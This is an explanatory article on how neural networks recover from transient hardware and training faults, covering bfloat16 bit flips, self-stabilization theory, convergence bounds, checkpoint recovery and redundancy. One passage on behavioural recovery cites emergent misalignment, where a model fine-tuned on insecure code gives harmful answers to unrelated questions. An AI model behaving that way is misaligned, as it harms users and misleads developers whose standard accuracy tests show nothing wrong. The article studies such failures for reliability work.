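# How neural networks recover from transient faults in weights, activations and training

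## Transient faults, recovery and self-stabilization

A transient fault is a disturbance whose cause ends, though the damage may outlast it. In a neural network, the damage can be one wrong bit in a stored number, one wrong result in a long calculation, or a drift in millions of weights after a period of training on bad data. Recovery means that the network returns to the state it should be in, and much of the difficulty lies in defining that state. An engineer may want exactly the old numbers back, only the old accuracy, or the behaviour that the developers intended. Computer scientists had a theory of this kind of recovery before modern neural networks existed. It goes back to a 1974 paper by Edsger Dijkstra, who named the property self-stabilization.

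### One training step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as a picture or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the network processes that input.

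Training sets a network's weights. For example, a network might have a single weight of 0.5 that multiplies the input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the forward pass computes an output of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The loss measures how wrong this output is. With squared error, it is (1 − 3)² = 4. The backward pass then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a larger weight would lower the loss. The optimizer, the rule that changes the weights, subtracts the gradient times a small factor, the learning rate, from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, the output 2.6 and the loss 0.16. Training a large language model repeats this process over many steps, updating billions of weights at once.

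Most optimizers for large models also carry numbers, called the optimizer state, from one step to the next. AdamW, a common choice, keeps a running average of each weight's gradients and another of their squares. It sets the size of each step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) trains small language models with settings under which the average of the gradients keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the average of the squares keeps 99.9%. With these settings, the influence of a single extremely large gradient falls to a tenth of its initial size after about 22 steps in the average of the gradients, but takes about 2,300 steps to do so in the average of the squares. For much of those 2,300 steps, the optimizer moves the affected weight too little.

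During inference, a trained network runs forward passes with fixed weights and no loss, gradients or optimizer, so nothing in ordinary inference corrects a faulty weight.

### How long faults last and where they strike

Engineers who study reliable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of the system's state that is wrong, and a failure as the event in which the service that users receive becomes incorrect. For example, a particle strike on a memory chip is a fault, the wrong weight in that memory is an error, and a nonsensical answer to a user is a failure, though many errors never lead to one.

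Faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens and is over. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on resilient training, lists high-energy particles from cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low operating voltage among the triggers, and puts the extent of the damage anywhere from a single bit to hundreds of lines of memory cells. A permanent fault stays: a point in a circuit sticks at 0 or 1 whatever the input. An intermittent fault comes and goes on the same faulty component, for instance on a circuit path that has become slightly too slow and gives wrong results only at certain voltages or clock speeds. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace permanent and intermittent faults alike to manufacturing defects that slipped through testing, to latent defects and to wear, and they treat intermittent faults as a form of permanent ones, because the defect remains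 even while its effects are absent. (Avižienis and colleagues use the word "intermittent" more widely, for transient physical faults together with design faults that engineers cannot reliably reproduce.)

Faults of any duration can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result without any error signal. Several developers have found it in their own clusters. Altenbernd and colleagues consider transient faults a comparatively rare source of it at ground level, and see defective or ageing components as the growing concern in large systems. Theories of recovery measure recovery time from the end of the last fault, so they may not apply to a chip that keeps producing errors every few hours.

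Faults also differ in where they strike, and the place largely decides what is left when the cause is gone.

| Place | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A particle flips a bit in the memory that holds a weight | The wrong weight, in every later calculation, until something overwrites it |
| Activations | A processor returns a wrong product in the forward pass | In inference, only the affected output; in training, also a somewhat wrong gradient |
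| Training arithmetic | A processor computes a wrong gradient or a wrong optimizer update | A wrong change to the weights, and often a trace in the optimizer state |
| Training data or reward | A batch carries wrong labels, or a scoring program rewards wrong answers for a day | Weights that fit the wrong target, throughout the network |

Tyagi and colleagues distinguish activation errors, which the network uses and then discards, from weight-gradient errors, which go straight into the parameters. This is a fair description of inference but slightly too simple for training. When Altenbernd and colleagues repeatedly injected errors into the forward pass of a small language model, the weights ended up different from those of a fault-free twin whichever forward computation they disturbed, even where the loss hardly moved. *TrainSDC* (2026) instead distinguishes faults in storage from faults in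 computation. A storage fault leaves a bad value in place, but error-correcting codes usually protect storage. An arithmetic error leaves no bad value in the hardware for the next calculation, which makes it harder to detect.

In self-stabilization theory, training a model for a day on wrong labels counts as a transient fault, even though no hardware fails. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (Duvignau, Raynal and Schiller, 2022) includes among transient faults any temporary violation of the assumptions on which the designers built the system, as long as the program code stays intact. Training assumes that the data and the reward express what the developers want. Wrong labels violate this assumption. It holds again when the correct data return, but the weights are still where the wrong labels left them. The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues covers an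 equally broad range of causes, including human mistakes, bad decisions and sabotage as well as radiation and wear.

A bit flip makes a calculation depart from what the arithmetic should have given, so running the same step again can expose it. Rerunning bad training, however, would produce the same bad weights, because the arithmetic was right at every step. Developers can find this fault only by comparing the result with what they wanted.

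### One flipped bit in bfloat16

How much damage a flipped bit does depends on which bit it is. Many developers train large networks in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits: 1 for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. If *s* is the sign bit, *E* the exponent field read as a whole number from 1 to 254, and *M* the mantissa field read as a whole number from 0 to 127, the value is

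(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *M*/128).

A weight of 2^−7, or about 0.0078, has *E* = 120, which is 01111000 in binary, and *M* = 0. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit makes *M* = 1 and multiplies the weight by 1 + 1/128, a change of 0.78%. Flipping the top exponent bit makes *E* = 248, or 11111000 in binary, so the weight becomes 2^(248 − 127) = 2^121.

| Bit flipped in the weight 2^−7 | New value | Effect |
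|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.00787 | 0.78% larger |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.0117 | 50% larger |
| Sign bit | −0.0078 | Same size, opposite sign |
| Lowest exponent bit | 2^−6 | Doubled |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2^−71 | Practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | 2^121, about 2.7 × 10^36 | Larger by a factor of 2^128 |

The top exponent bit is dangerous because trained weights are mostly small. Every number of magnitude below 2 has a 0 in that bit, and flipping it to 1 makes the number enormous. For a weight between 1 and 2, the flip turns the exponent field into all ones, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity). *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how these abnormal values spread through the later layers of a language model in use, whose output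 may then drift in meaning, lose coherence or break off.

Measurements roughly agree with the arithmetic. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit position in turn in the inputs of matrix multiplications during bfloat16 training, and only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the evaluation loss. Sign flips did not, even though they change a number by twice its size. The experiment disturbed only a small part of one processor in one training step out of ten, so it does not show that sign flips are harmless in general.

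### Dijkstra's definition

In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Dijkstra (1974) considered networks of simple machines, each of which can read only its own state and the states of its neighbours. A machine may change its state, or "move", when a certain condition on these states, called a privilege, holds. A criterion for the whole network determines which of its states are legitimate, meaning that they belong to correct operation.

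The system is self-stabilizing if, from any initial state and regardless of which privileged machine moves each time, at least one machine can always move and the system always reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves. This guarantee is called convergence. Closure means that every possible move from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state. Both names come from *Closure and convergence* (Arora and Gouda, 1993), whose closure condition is wider because it also applies while faults are still occurring and requires the state to remain within some larger set.

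Dijkstra's first solution can be run by hand with three machines in a ring, each holding the number 0, 1 or 2. Machine 0 can move when its number equals machine 2's, and it then adds 1, going from 2 back to 0. Machines 1 and 2 can each move when their number differs from that of the machine before them, and they then copy that number. The system is operating correctly when exactly one machine can move. From 0, 0, 0, only machine 0 can move, which gives 1, 0, 0. Then only machine 1 can move, which gives 1, 1, 0, and then only machine 2, which gives 1, 1, 1 and makes it machine 0's turn again.

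If a fault changes 0, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0, all three machines can move. The ring becomes 1, 1, 0 if machine 0 moves first, 0, 0, 0 if machine 1 does, and 0, 1, 1 if machine 2 does. In each case exactly one machine then has the turn, and the turn continues round the ring. The ring recovers without any machine detecting an error or holding a copy of the old state. It does not have to return to that state, since 1, 1, 0 is as legitimate as 0, 0, 0.

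All this assumes that the rules themselves survive the fault. Dijkstra's paper makes this assumption implicitly, and later work states it. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (Rickmann, 2015) explains that a self-stabilizing algorithm can cope with any corruption of working memory, but not of the read-only memory that holds the program. *Self-Stabilization and Recovery*, a set of lecture notes, raises the case of a bit flip that makes a machine stop running the algorithm.

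This presupposition is important for neural networks because what a network has learned is stored in its weights. The code that runs a language model is a general routine for multiplying tables of numbers, and the same code runs a good model and a useless one. In inference, then, the weights are the program and the activations are its working memory. Dijkstra's definition therefore covers faults in activations but not faults in weights, which change the program's rules. *Computational Tradeoffs in Biological Neural Networks* (2016) studies networks of spiking neurons with fixed connection weights. These networks pick out a single winner from any initial pattern of firing, which makes them self-stabilizing in Dijkstra's sense, but the paper does not address how learning would produce the weights.

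During training, the weights and optimizer state become the working memory, and the program consists of the training code, the loss and the data. A flipped weight, or weights displaced by a bad phase of training, can then be treated as an unusual starting state, and the question is whether further training on good data restores the network. The answer doesn't follow from the definition of self-stabilization, because nobody designed ordinary training to converge from every starting state.

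According to a theorem in the lecture notes, a self-stabilizing algorithm can never terminate unless each machine has a single output that is always correct. A fault could put a machine into the finished state with a wrong result, and a finished machine does nothing more. By the same reasoning, a network whose weights are frozen after training cannot repair them by itself, so some other process has to keep checking or reloading them.

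### Masking, rollback and the kinds of recovery

A system can also satisfy its specification continually, even while faults occur. Arora and Kulkarni (1998) call this masking tolerance in *Designing masking fault-tolerance via nonmasking fault-tolerance*. Nonmasking tolerance guarantees only that the system returns to its specification once faults stop. Self-stabilization is a form of nonmasking tolerance, so users of a self-stabilizing system may see wrong results until it recovers.

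Three processors that compute the same thing and vote on the result mask an error in any one of them. Error-correcting memory masks a single flipped bit. The common kind, as Altenbernd and colleagues note, can detect two flipped bits but not repair them, and it does not cover errors that arise during computation. Networks also mask some errors by accident, as when a wrong activation is multiplied by a weight near zero. If accuracy never falls after a fault, the experiment shows that the network tolerated the fault, but not that it can recover from one.

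The simplest way to recover from a fault is to restore a saved copy of the training state. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which for an exact restart must contain the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generators. After a fault, the operators or the program load an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, which is called a rollback. A rollback loses the work done since the checkpoint, and it depends on an operator or a program detecting the fault. A checkpoint saved after a silent fault also contains the damage.

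Rolling back to a good checkpoint achieves *state recovery*, meaning that the stored weights and training state again exactly match the fault-free ones. The controller in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026), for example, uses a separate measurement to evaluate each update the optimizer proposes, and rolls back when it detects instability. The match holds at the moment of restoration, but later steps may differ from the original run because even fault-free runs on parallel hardware can differ slightly. *TrainSDC* repeats its fault-free runs to estimate that variation.

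*Performance recovery* requires only that the loss or accuracy return to its fault-free level, whatever the weights are. In the one-weight network above, the weight and the loss recover together, because 1.5 is the only weight that gives the right answer. Suppose a fault reverses the sign of the first gradient, so that the weight goes from 0.5 to −0.3 instead of 1.3. The next two correct steps take it to 1.14 and then to about 1.43, approaching 1.5. A large network can reach nearly the same loss with many different sets of weights, so its loss can recover even if its weights do not. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this on a small scale. Some of their forward-pass faults caused brief spikes in the training loss, which went straight back to its previous level, but the weights still differed from those of the undisturbed twin.

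*Behavioural recovery* means that the model again acts as its developers intended, including on inputs that accuracy tests do not cover. For example, a language model fine-tuned on insecure code may begin to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After further training, the model has recovered behaviourally if it answers such questions as intended, not merely if it writes secure code again. Its scores on standard knowledge tests may never have dropped, in which case normal scores are no evidence of behavioural recovery.

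## Convergence theory of training after a disturbance

Whether further training on good data restores a disturbed network depends on where training leads from the weights the disturbance left. In *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018) analyzed the case where every correct step brings the weights closer to one best solution. In that case, training always recovers once the faults stop, and a short formula gives an upper bound on the number of extra steps it needs. Neural networks only partly fit this case.

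### A disturbance as a worse starting point

Let *x*(*k*) be the list of all weights after *k* steps of undisturbed training. A training step is a function *f* that turns the current weights into the next ones, so *x*(*k*+1) = *f*(*x*(*k*)). For the disturbed run, Qiao and colleagues write *y*(*k*) for the weights and δ(*k*) for whatever a fault adds to them before the next step:

*y*(*k*+1) = *f*(*y*(*k*) + δ(*k*)).

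Both runs start from the same weights. The disturbance δ(*k*) can have any cause, size or direction. For a flipped bit in one weight, δ(*k*) has a single non-zero entry. A day of training on wrong labels can count as one large δ(*k*), equal to the weights at the end of that day minus those at its start. Qiao and colleagues treat even an ordinary rollback as a disturbance, because it replaces the current weights with older ones.

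Their main assumption is contraction. There is a best solution *x*∗, and one correct step from any point, disturbed or not, multiplies the distance to *x*∗ by at most a constant *c* between 0 and 1. If the disturbances are random, this only has to hold on average. The one-weight network of the previous section contracts with *c* = 0.2. Its weight starts at 0.5, which is 1 away from the solution of 1.5, and the first correct step leaves it 0.2 away.

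Just after a disturbance, the distance to *x*∗ is at most the old distance plus the size of the disturbance. The next step then shrinks the total:

‖*y*(*k*+1) − *x*∗‖ ≤ *c* (‖*y*(*k*) − *x*∗‖ + ‖δ(*k*)‖).

Applying this inequality over and over gives the distance after *k* steps. All *k* steps have shrunk the initial distance, which leaves *c*^*k* of it. Only the steps after step *l* have shrunk a disturbance that struck then, which leaves *c*^(*k* − *l*) of it. Taking out the common factor *c*^*k* gives

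‖*y*(*k*) − *x*∗‖ ≤ *c*^*k* (‖*x*(0) − *x*∗‖ + Δ),

where Δ is the sum of all the disturbances, each divided by *c* to the power of the step at which it struck. At worst, then, the disturbed run is as far along as an undisturbed run that started Δ farther from the solution.

An undisturbed run that starts at distance *D* comes within a target distance ε after log(*D*/ε) / log(1/*c*) steps. Putting *D* + Δ in place of *D* and subtracting the original number makes the target cancel out:

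extra steps ≤ log(1 + Δ/‖*x*(0) − *x*∗‖) / log(1/*c*).

Qiao and colleagues call this number of extra steps the iteration cost. In the one-weight network, a reversed gradient left the weight at −0.3 instead of 1.3 after step 1, a disturbance of 1.6. This makes Δ = 1.6/0.2 = 8, and the bound is log 9 / log 5, or about 1.4 steps. Training runs in whole steps, so the network needs two extra steps.

### Why a late disturbance costs more

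Suppose that *c* is 0.99, training starts at a distance of 10 from the solution, and a single disturbance of size 1 occurs. If it occurs at step 100, Δ is 1/0.99^100, or about 2.73, and the bound is log(1.273) / log(1/0.99), or about 24 extra steps. If it occurs at step 500, Δ is about 152 and the bound is about 277 extra steps.

| Step at which the disturbance strikes | Distance just before | Largest distance just after | Extra steps, at most |
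|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 4.66 | 24 |
| 300 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 111 |
| 500 | 0.066 | 1.066 | 277 |

Each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, so steps near the solution reduce it very little. A disturbance of size 1 at step 100 raises the distance to 4.66, about where it was at step 76. At step 500, the same disturbance raises it to 1.066, about where it was at step 223.

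These figures are for a disturbance that points directly away from the solution. If it points sideways and training contracts equally in all directions, the distance at step 100 grows only from 3.66 to 3.79, and the run loses about 4 steps instead of 24. A sideways disturbance at step 500 still loses the run about 271 steps, because the disturbance is much larger than the remaining distance. The delay from a late disturbance also matters only when high accuracy is needed. If a distance of 2 is good enough, the run reaches it by step 160, and the disturbance at step 500 doesn't push the distance back above 2.

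Qiao and colleagues compared the bound with how much disturbances actually slowed training. The bound was fairly tight on a quadratic problem with four variables, though some random disturbances sped training up. When they trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on images of handwritten digits, random disturbances slowed training much less than the bound allows, while disturbances pointing away from the solution came close to the bound. Resetting a random share of the weights to their initial values slowed training nearly as much as the worst case. This reset test is more relevant to engineers, because recovery from a checkpoint also replaces weights with values from earlier in training.

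### Where neural networks depart from the assumptions

If the loss is strongly convex, shaped like a single bowl that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate contracts towards the minimum from any starting point. This is a very strong property. If a flipped exponent bit at step 100 of the example raised a weight to about 2^121, the bound would still guarantee recovery within about 8,200 extra steps, because this number grows only with the logarithm of the disturbance. In a real network, a weight of that size can turn the loss into infinity or NaN, and the gradient then gives the optimizer no usable direction for recovery.

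A neural network's loss can have several minima, and a disturbance can change which one training reaches. For example, the loss (*w*² − 1)² for a single weight *w* has two equally good solutions, 1 and −1. If a disturbance moves the weight from 0.8 to −0.2, fault-free training then takes it to −1. The loss still falls to zero, but the weight ends at −1 instead of 1. Qiao and colleagues extend their bound to some losses with several minima, provided the disturbance leaves the weights in the basin of attraction of *x*∗, the region from which training converges to *x*∗. They don't estimate how large a disturbance can be before it pushes a network out of that basin, and they leave the case where it does to future work. Finding out how often large networks end up at a different solution requires comparing disturbed and undisturbed runs.

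The assumption of a constant *c* also fails for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small random batch of data. This makes the gradient noisy, so the usual theory assumes that the steps shrink over time to let the weights settle. Qiao and colleagues sketch this case in an appendix, where the factor in each step approaches 1. If the factor for the squared distance is 1 − 1/*k* at step *k*, then, ignoring gradient noise, the squared distance left by a disturbance at step 500 halves by step 1,000 and falls to a tenth only by step 5,000. With a constant *c* = 0.99, it would fall to a tenth in about 115 steps.

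The theory also covers only the model's parameters. With AdamW, the next weights depend on the optimizer state too, and a disturbance to that state decays at its own slow rate, however quickly the weights would contract. A complete theory would have to include both in *y*(*k*) and show that they contract together.

*x*∗ minimises the training loss, so returning to it achieves behavioural recovery only to the extent that the loss captures what the developers intended.

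### Faults that never stop

The bound on extra steps assumes that no fault strikes after some time *T*. If disturbances of any size can continue forever, convergence is not guaranteed, because a new one can always undo the latest progress. Qiao and colleagues can still give a limit if every disturbance is no larger than Δ, which here means the size of the largest single disturbance, not the weighted sum.

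Suppose a disturbance of size Δ strikes before every step. The distance *d* to the solution stops shrinking when one step removes exactly as much as the disturbance adds, so that *d* = *c*(*d* + Δ). Solving for *d* gives an error floor of

(*c*/(1 − *c*)) Δ.

With *c* = 0.99, the floor is 99Δ. Disturbances of size 1 could therefore leave the weights 99 away from the solution, much farther than the starting distance of 10. If the disturbances are at most 0.001, the floor is about 0.1. Rounding to a low-precision number format is a small, permanent disturbance of this kind.

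The floor is lower when the faults are further apart. In the same example, with a disturbance of size 1 every 500 steps, the run gets within about 0.007 of the solution before the next disturbance. An intermittent processor fault that corrupts one step in several hundred may therefore do little lasting harm, provided that each error is small and training contracts. However, a run that stops just after an error has no time to recover from it.

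### Recovery from part of a checkpoint

Qiao and colleagues used their bound to design SCAR, a recovery system for training in which several server machines each hold part of the weights. When a machine fails, only the weights on that machine are lost. Ordinary recovery reloads the whole checkpoint on every machine, which also discards the progress of the machines that survived. SCAR reloads only the lost weights.

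The disturbance from this partial reload is never larger than that from a full rollback. If the failure destroys a random fraction *p* of the weights, the expected squared size of the disturbance is *p* times that of a full rollback. Losing a quarter of the weights therefore causes a disturbance about half as large, which reduces the bound on the number of extra iterations needed to recover.

SCAR also changes what the checkpoint contains. It might save an eighth of the weights eight times as often, choosing those that have changed most since SCAR last saved them. This writes the same amount of data as before but keeps the saved copy closer to the current weights. The choice of weights is essential, because when Qiao and colleagues picked them at random, saving smaller parts more often nearly always raised the iteration cost.

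They tested SCAR on logistic regression, matrix factorization (for predicting film and joke ratings), latent Dirichlet allocation (a topic model for text), and a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. After a loss of half the weights, partial reloading alone reduced the number of extra training steps by 31% to 62% compared with a full rollback. Adding the more frequent, selective saving increased the reduction to between 78% and 95%. The experiments counted the steps until training met a set criterion for model quality, so they measured performance recovery, whereas the theorem concerns the distance between weights. Only one of the four models was a neural network, and none was a language model.

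*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that applies similar ideas to language models. It saves a layer, with its optimizer state, only when the layer's accumulated relative change passes a threshold, by default about 0.1% for most layers. After a crash, it combines the latest saved version of every layer and continues without a rollback, although the layers come from different steps. The researchers caused three such crashes while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and the loss afterwards differed from that of the undisturbed run by at most 0.54%. This tested only small disturbances, because the threshold had kept most layers close to their saved copies.

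Sun and colleagues also prove that recovery does not worsen the long-run convergence rate, but the proof assumes a convex loss and its bounds are very loose. One step bounds how much AdamW's average of squared gradients can change between saving a layer and the crash. With a decay factor of 0.999 and the longest gap the system allowed, 1,000 steps, this bound is about 1.26 times the largest possible squared gradient. The average can never exceed the largest squared gradient, so the bound adds no information for these settings. The loss curves are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

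Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, keep no saved copy of most layers. They divide a model into stages, groups of consecutive layers on different machines, and rebuild a lost stage as a weighted average of the stages before and after it. This disturbs the model much more than restoring an outdated copy does. Their theory, which again assumes convexity, adds an error term for every failure, and the term grows with the difference between the lost stage and its replacement.

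Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how many extra iterations failures cause. A model with 500 million parameters had to reach a fixed validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. Dividing the reported training times by the time per iteration gives about 10,000 iterations without the effect of failures. Training with rebuilt stages still reached the target, but it took about 14,500 iterations when each stage had a 5% chance of failing in any hour, and about 22,000 when the chance was 16%. Rolling back to ordinary checkpoints took about 22,000 iterations even at 5%, because every failure discarded recent work.

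All three systems handle detected failures, in which a machine disappears and the operators know which weights were lost with it. None of them checks whether the surviving weights are correct. In SCAR, silent corruption could even reach the checkpoint sooner than usual, because SCAR first saves the weights that have changed most, and these include any weight that a flipped exponent bit has made enormous.

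### Feedback that limits the curvature of the loss

The contraction factor of gradient descent depends on the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along a single direction is approximately ½*Sw*², where *w* is the distance from the minimum and *S* is the curvature. With a learning rate of η, one step multiplies *w* by 1 − η*S*. In the one-weight network, *S* is 8 and η is 0.1, which gives the factor of 0.2. If η were 0.3, the factor would be −1.4, and every step would land on the opposite side of the minimum and farther from it. The distance shrinks only while *S* is below 2/η.

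In a network with many weights, the curvature differs between directions and changes during training. Its largest value, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues (2021), gradient descent on the full dataset typically increased the sharpness until it reached 2/η. The sharpness then hovered around that value while the loss continued to fall unevenly, a regime known as the edge of stability. In this regime, steps do not contract along the sharpest direction, so the assumption of Qiao and colleagues fails even though training works.

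Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why such a run does not simply diverge. They follow two numbers: *x*, the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction, and *y*, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, one step changes them to

*x*(*t*+1) ≈ −(1 + η*y*(*t*)) *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t*+1) ≈ *y*(*t*) + η(α − β*x*(*t*)²/2).

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training pushes the sharpness up, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. In one of their runs, η was 0.02, so the threshold was 100, and a small network reached it after about 2,200 steps. While *x* is small, the sharpness keeps rising. If it reaches 110, each step multiplies *x* by 1 − 0.02 × 110 = −1.2, and the weights swing from side to side more and more widely. The loss includes a term of about ½*Sx*², so wide swings raise the loss more where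 the curvature is high. Once the size of *x* exceeds √(2α/β), this term dominates, and gradient descent moves towards weights where the loss curves less. When the sharpness has fallen to 90, the factor is −0.8, so the swings die down and the sharpness begins to rise again.

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes the average effect of these cycles as a slow drift towards lower sharpness on top of ordinary gradient descent. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and for a limited number of steps, the weights stay close to the path of an idealized method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their predictions matched measurements on small image networks and a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

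This feedback stabilizes the sharpness and the size of the swings along one direction. It works the same way regardless of what the loss measures, so the sharpness of a network trained on wrong labels can hover at 2/η just as steadily. If a fault displaces weights in other directions, the feedback does not restore them. Only ordinary gradient descent acts on that displacement, so the uncertainty about basins described above still applies.

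This self-stabilization also differs from Dijkstra's, which requires recovery from every starting state. Damian and colleagues note that training may diverge before the feedback takes hold if the sharpness starts far above 2/η. Training may therefore recover from a fault that raises the sharpness slightly but diverge after one that multiplies it. They analyse a single unstable direction, and their experiments look much more chaotic when several directions are unstable. They also assume that training keeps pushing the sharpness up, without explaining why it does, and they do not prove that the run eventually converges.

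At the edge of stability, the loss exceeds that of the idealized path by about *x*²/η, so it spikes whenever the swings are wide. Because such spikes can appear and subside in a run without any fault, engineers can't conclude from a subsiding spike alone that training has repaired a fault.

The original theory leaves out the batches that large models train on. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) extends it to stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate. Batch noise keeps the weights swinging along the sharpest direction, which strengthens the pull towards lower curvature. The sharpness should then settle about ηβσ²/(4α) below 2/η, where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction.

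Liao and colleagues tested their formula on small networks with 5,000 images and a threshold of 200. In a simple fully connected network, the sharpness settled at about 208 with the full dataset and 191 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, the values were 202 and 131. As batch size grew, the gap shrank somewhat faster than the formula predicts. They acknowledge that the formula's absolute values depend heavily on how they measure α, so their experiments support the trend better than the exact size of the gap.

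The threshold also changes with the optimizer, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adjusts 2/η to account for this. The paper lists several proposed mechanisms besides that of Damian and colleagues, including oscillations that repeat every two steps.

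## Theory of redundancy in neural networks

A network in use takes no training steps, so it cannot recover the way convergence theory describes. It can still give correct outputs despite a fault if it has redundancy, meaning more components than the task needs. The theory of redundancy is older than that of self-stabilization. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that each fail occasionally.

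### Voting on unreliable copies

Von Neumann's machines consist of simple parts, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose output is either on or off. In each operation, a part gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. Without redundancy, these errors build up, as in his example of a memory that holds a single bit by feeding its output back into its input. Each cycle flips the bit with probability ε, and a second flip undoes the first, so the difference between ½ and the probability that the bit is right is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each cycle. With ε = 0.01, the bit is right with probability only 0.51 after 200 cycles.

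The simplest remedy is to run three copies of a calculation and take the majority result. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3η²(1 − η), and all three with probability η³, so the majority is wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³.

With η = 0.01, this is 0.000298, or about 0.0003. Voting has reduced the error rate by a factor of about 34.

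This assumes a perfect voter. If the voter itself fails with probability 0.01, the result is wrong with probability about 0.0103, slightly worse than a single copy. A machine with a single output line can never be more reliable than the last part on that line. Voting can still stop errors from growing during a long calculation, because each vote removes most of the errors that earlier steps introduced. Von Neumann proved that his construction achieves this if ε is below 0.0073, but each additional step roughly triples the number of parts, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 3^160, or 2 × 10^76, parts.

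His second construction, multiplexing, avoids this growth and the limit set by the last part. It replaces every line with a bundle of thousands of lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are. An operation on two bundles can add their errors together, so a restoring stage follows it. In the simplest version, each output line takes the majority value of three randomly chosen input lines. Ignoring errors in the restoring stages themselves, if 20% of the lines are wrong, one stage reduces the share to about 10%, a second to 3% and a third to 0.3%.

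Multiplexing works if ε is below about 0.0107. For ε = 0.005, the probability that an operation fails is about 3% with 1,000 lines per bundle and two or three in ten billion with 10,000. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of his time.

### Copies that share a mistake

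Voting works only to the extent that the copies fail independently. Von Neumann shuffled the lines between stages for this reason, and warned that a machine with feedback might otherwise preserve or amplify its mistakes. He also called his assumption of a constant error probability unrealistic, since a part's reliability may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings.

Even a small proportion of shared errors removes much of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of these errors have a common cause and affect all three at once. The majority vote is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as with independent copies. If half the errors are shared, the figure is 0.51%. If all of them are, it is 1%, the same as for a single copy.

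When three copies of a neural network vote on an output, the cause of a fault largely determines how much of the error they share. A particle that flips a bit in one copy's memory leaves the other two intact, but if the bit flipped before engineers made the copies, all three contain the wrong weight. Bad training data can also cause shared errors in networks that never shared any weights. Three networks trained from different random starting points on the same wrong labels tend to learn the same wrong answers, and they then vote for them unanimously. Keeping replicas on spare machines doesn't protect against shared errors either.

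### When a wide network tolerates failed neurons

A wide network may need no separate copies, because many of its neurons contribute to the same output. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, calculated how much the output changes when neurons crash at random. In their model, each neuron in a layer outputs 0 with probability *p*, independently of the others. Calculating the effect exactly for any network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids a running time that explodes with the size of the network. They therefore derived an approximation for networks that meet three assumptions:

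- Crashes are rare, with *p* of roughly 0.0001 to 0.001.
- Every layer has at least about 100 neurons.
- As the layers become wider, the network approaches a smooth limit in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things, and the first and second derivatives of its output stay bounded.

The third assumption is the strongest. It implies that each neuron's influence is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of neurons in the layer.

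Let *a*ᵢ be the approximate change in the output if neuron *i* alone crashes. It equals minus the neuron's activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. The total change Δ then has approximately

mean *p* Σ *a*ᵢ and variance *p* Σ *a*ᵢ².

The errors of these approximations are at most of order (*p* + 1/*n*)² for the mean and (*p* + 1/*n*)³ for the variance.

Because the variance contains squares, having many neurons helps only if no small group carries the output. For example, a layer might have 1,000 neurons, *p* = 0.001 and a fault-free output of 1.

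| How the neurons produce the output | Average output with crashes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 contribute equally | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Ten contribute half, the other 990 the rest | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| One contributes everything | 0.999 | 0.032 |

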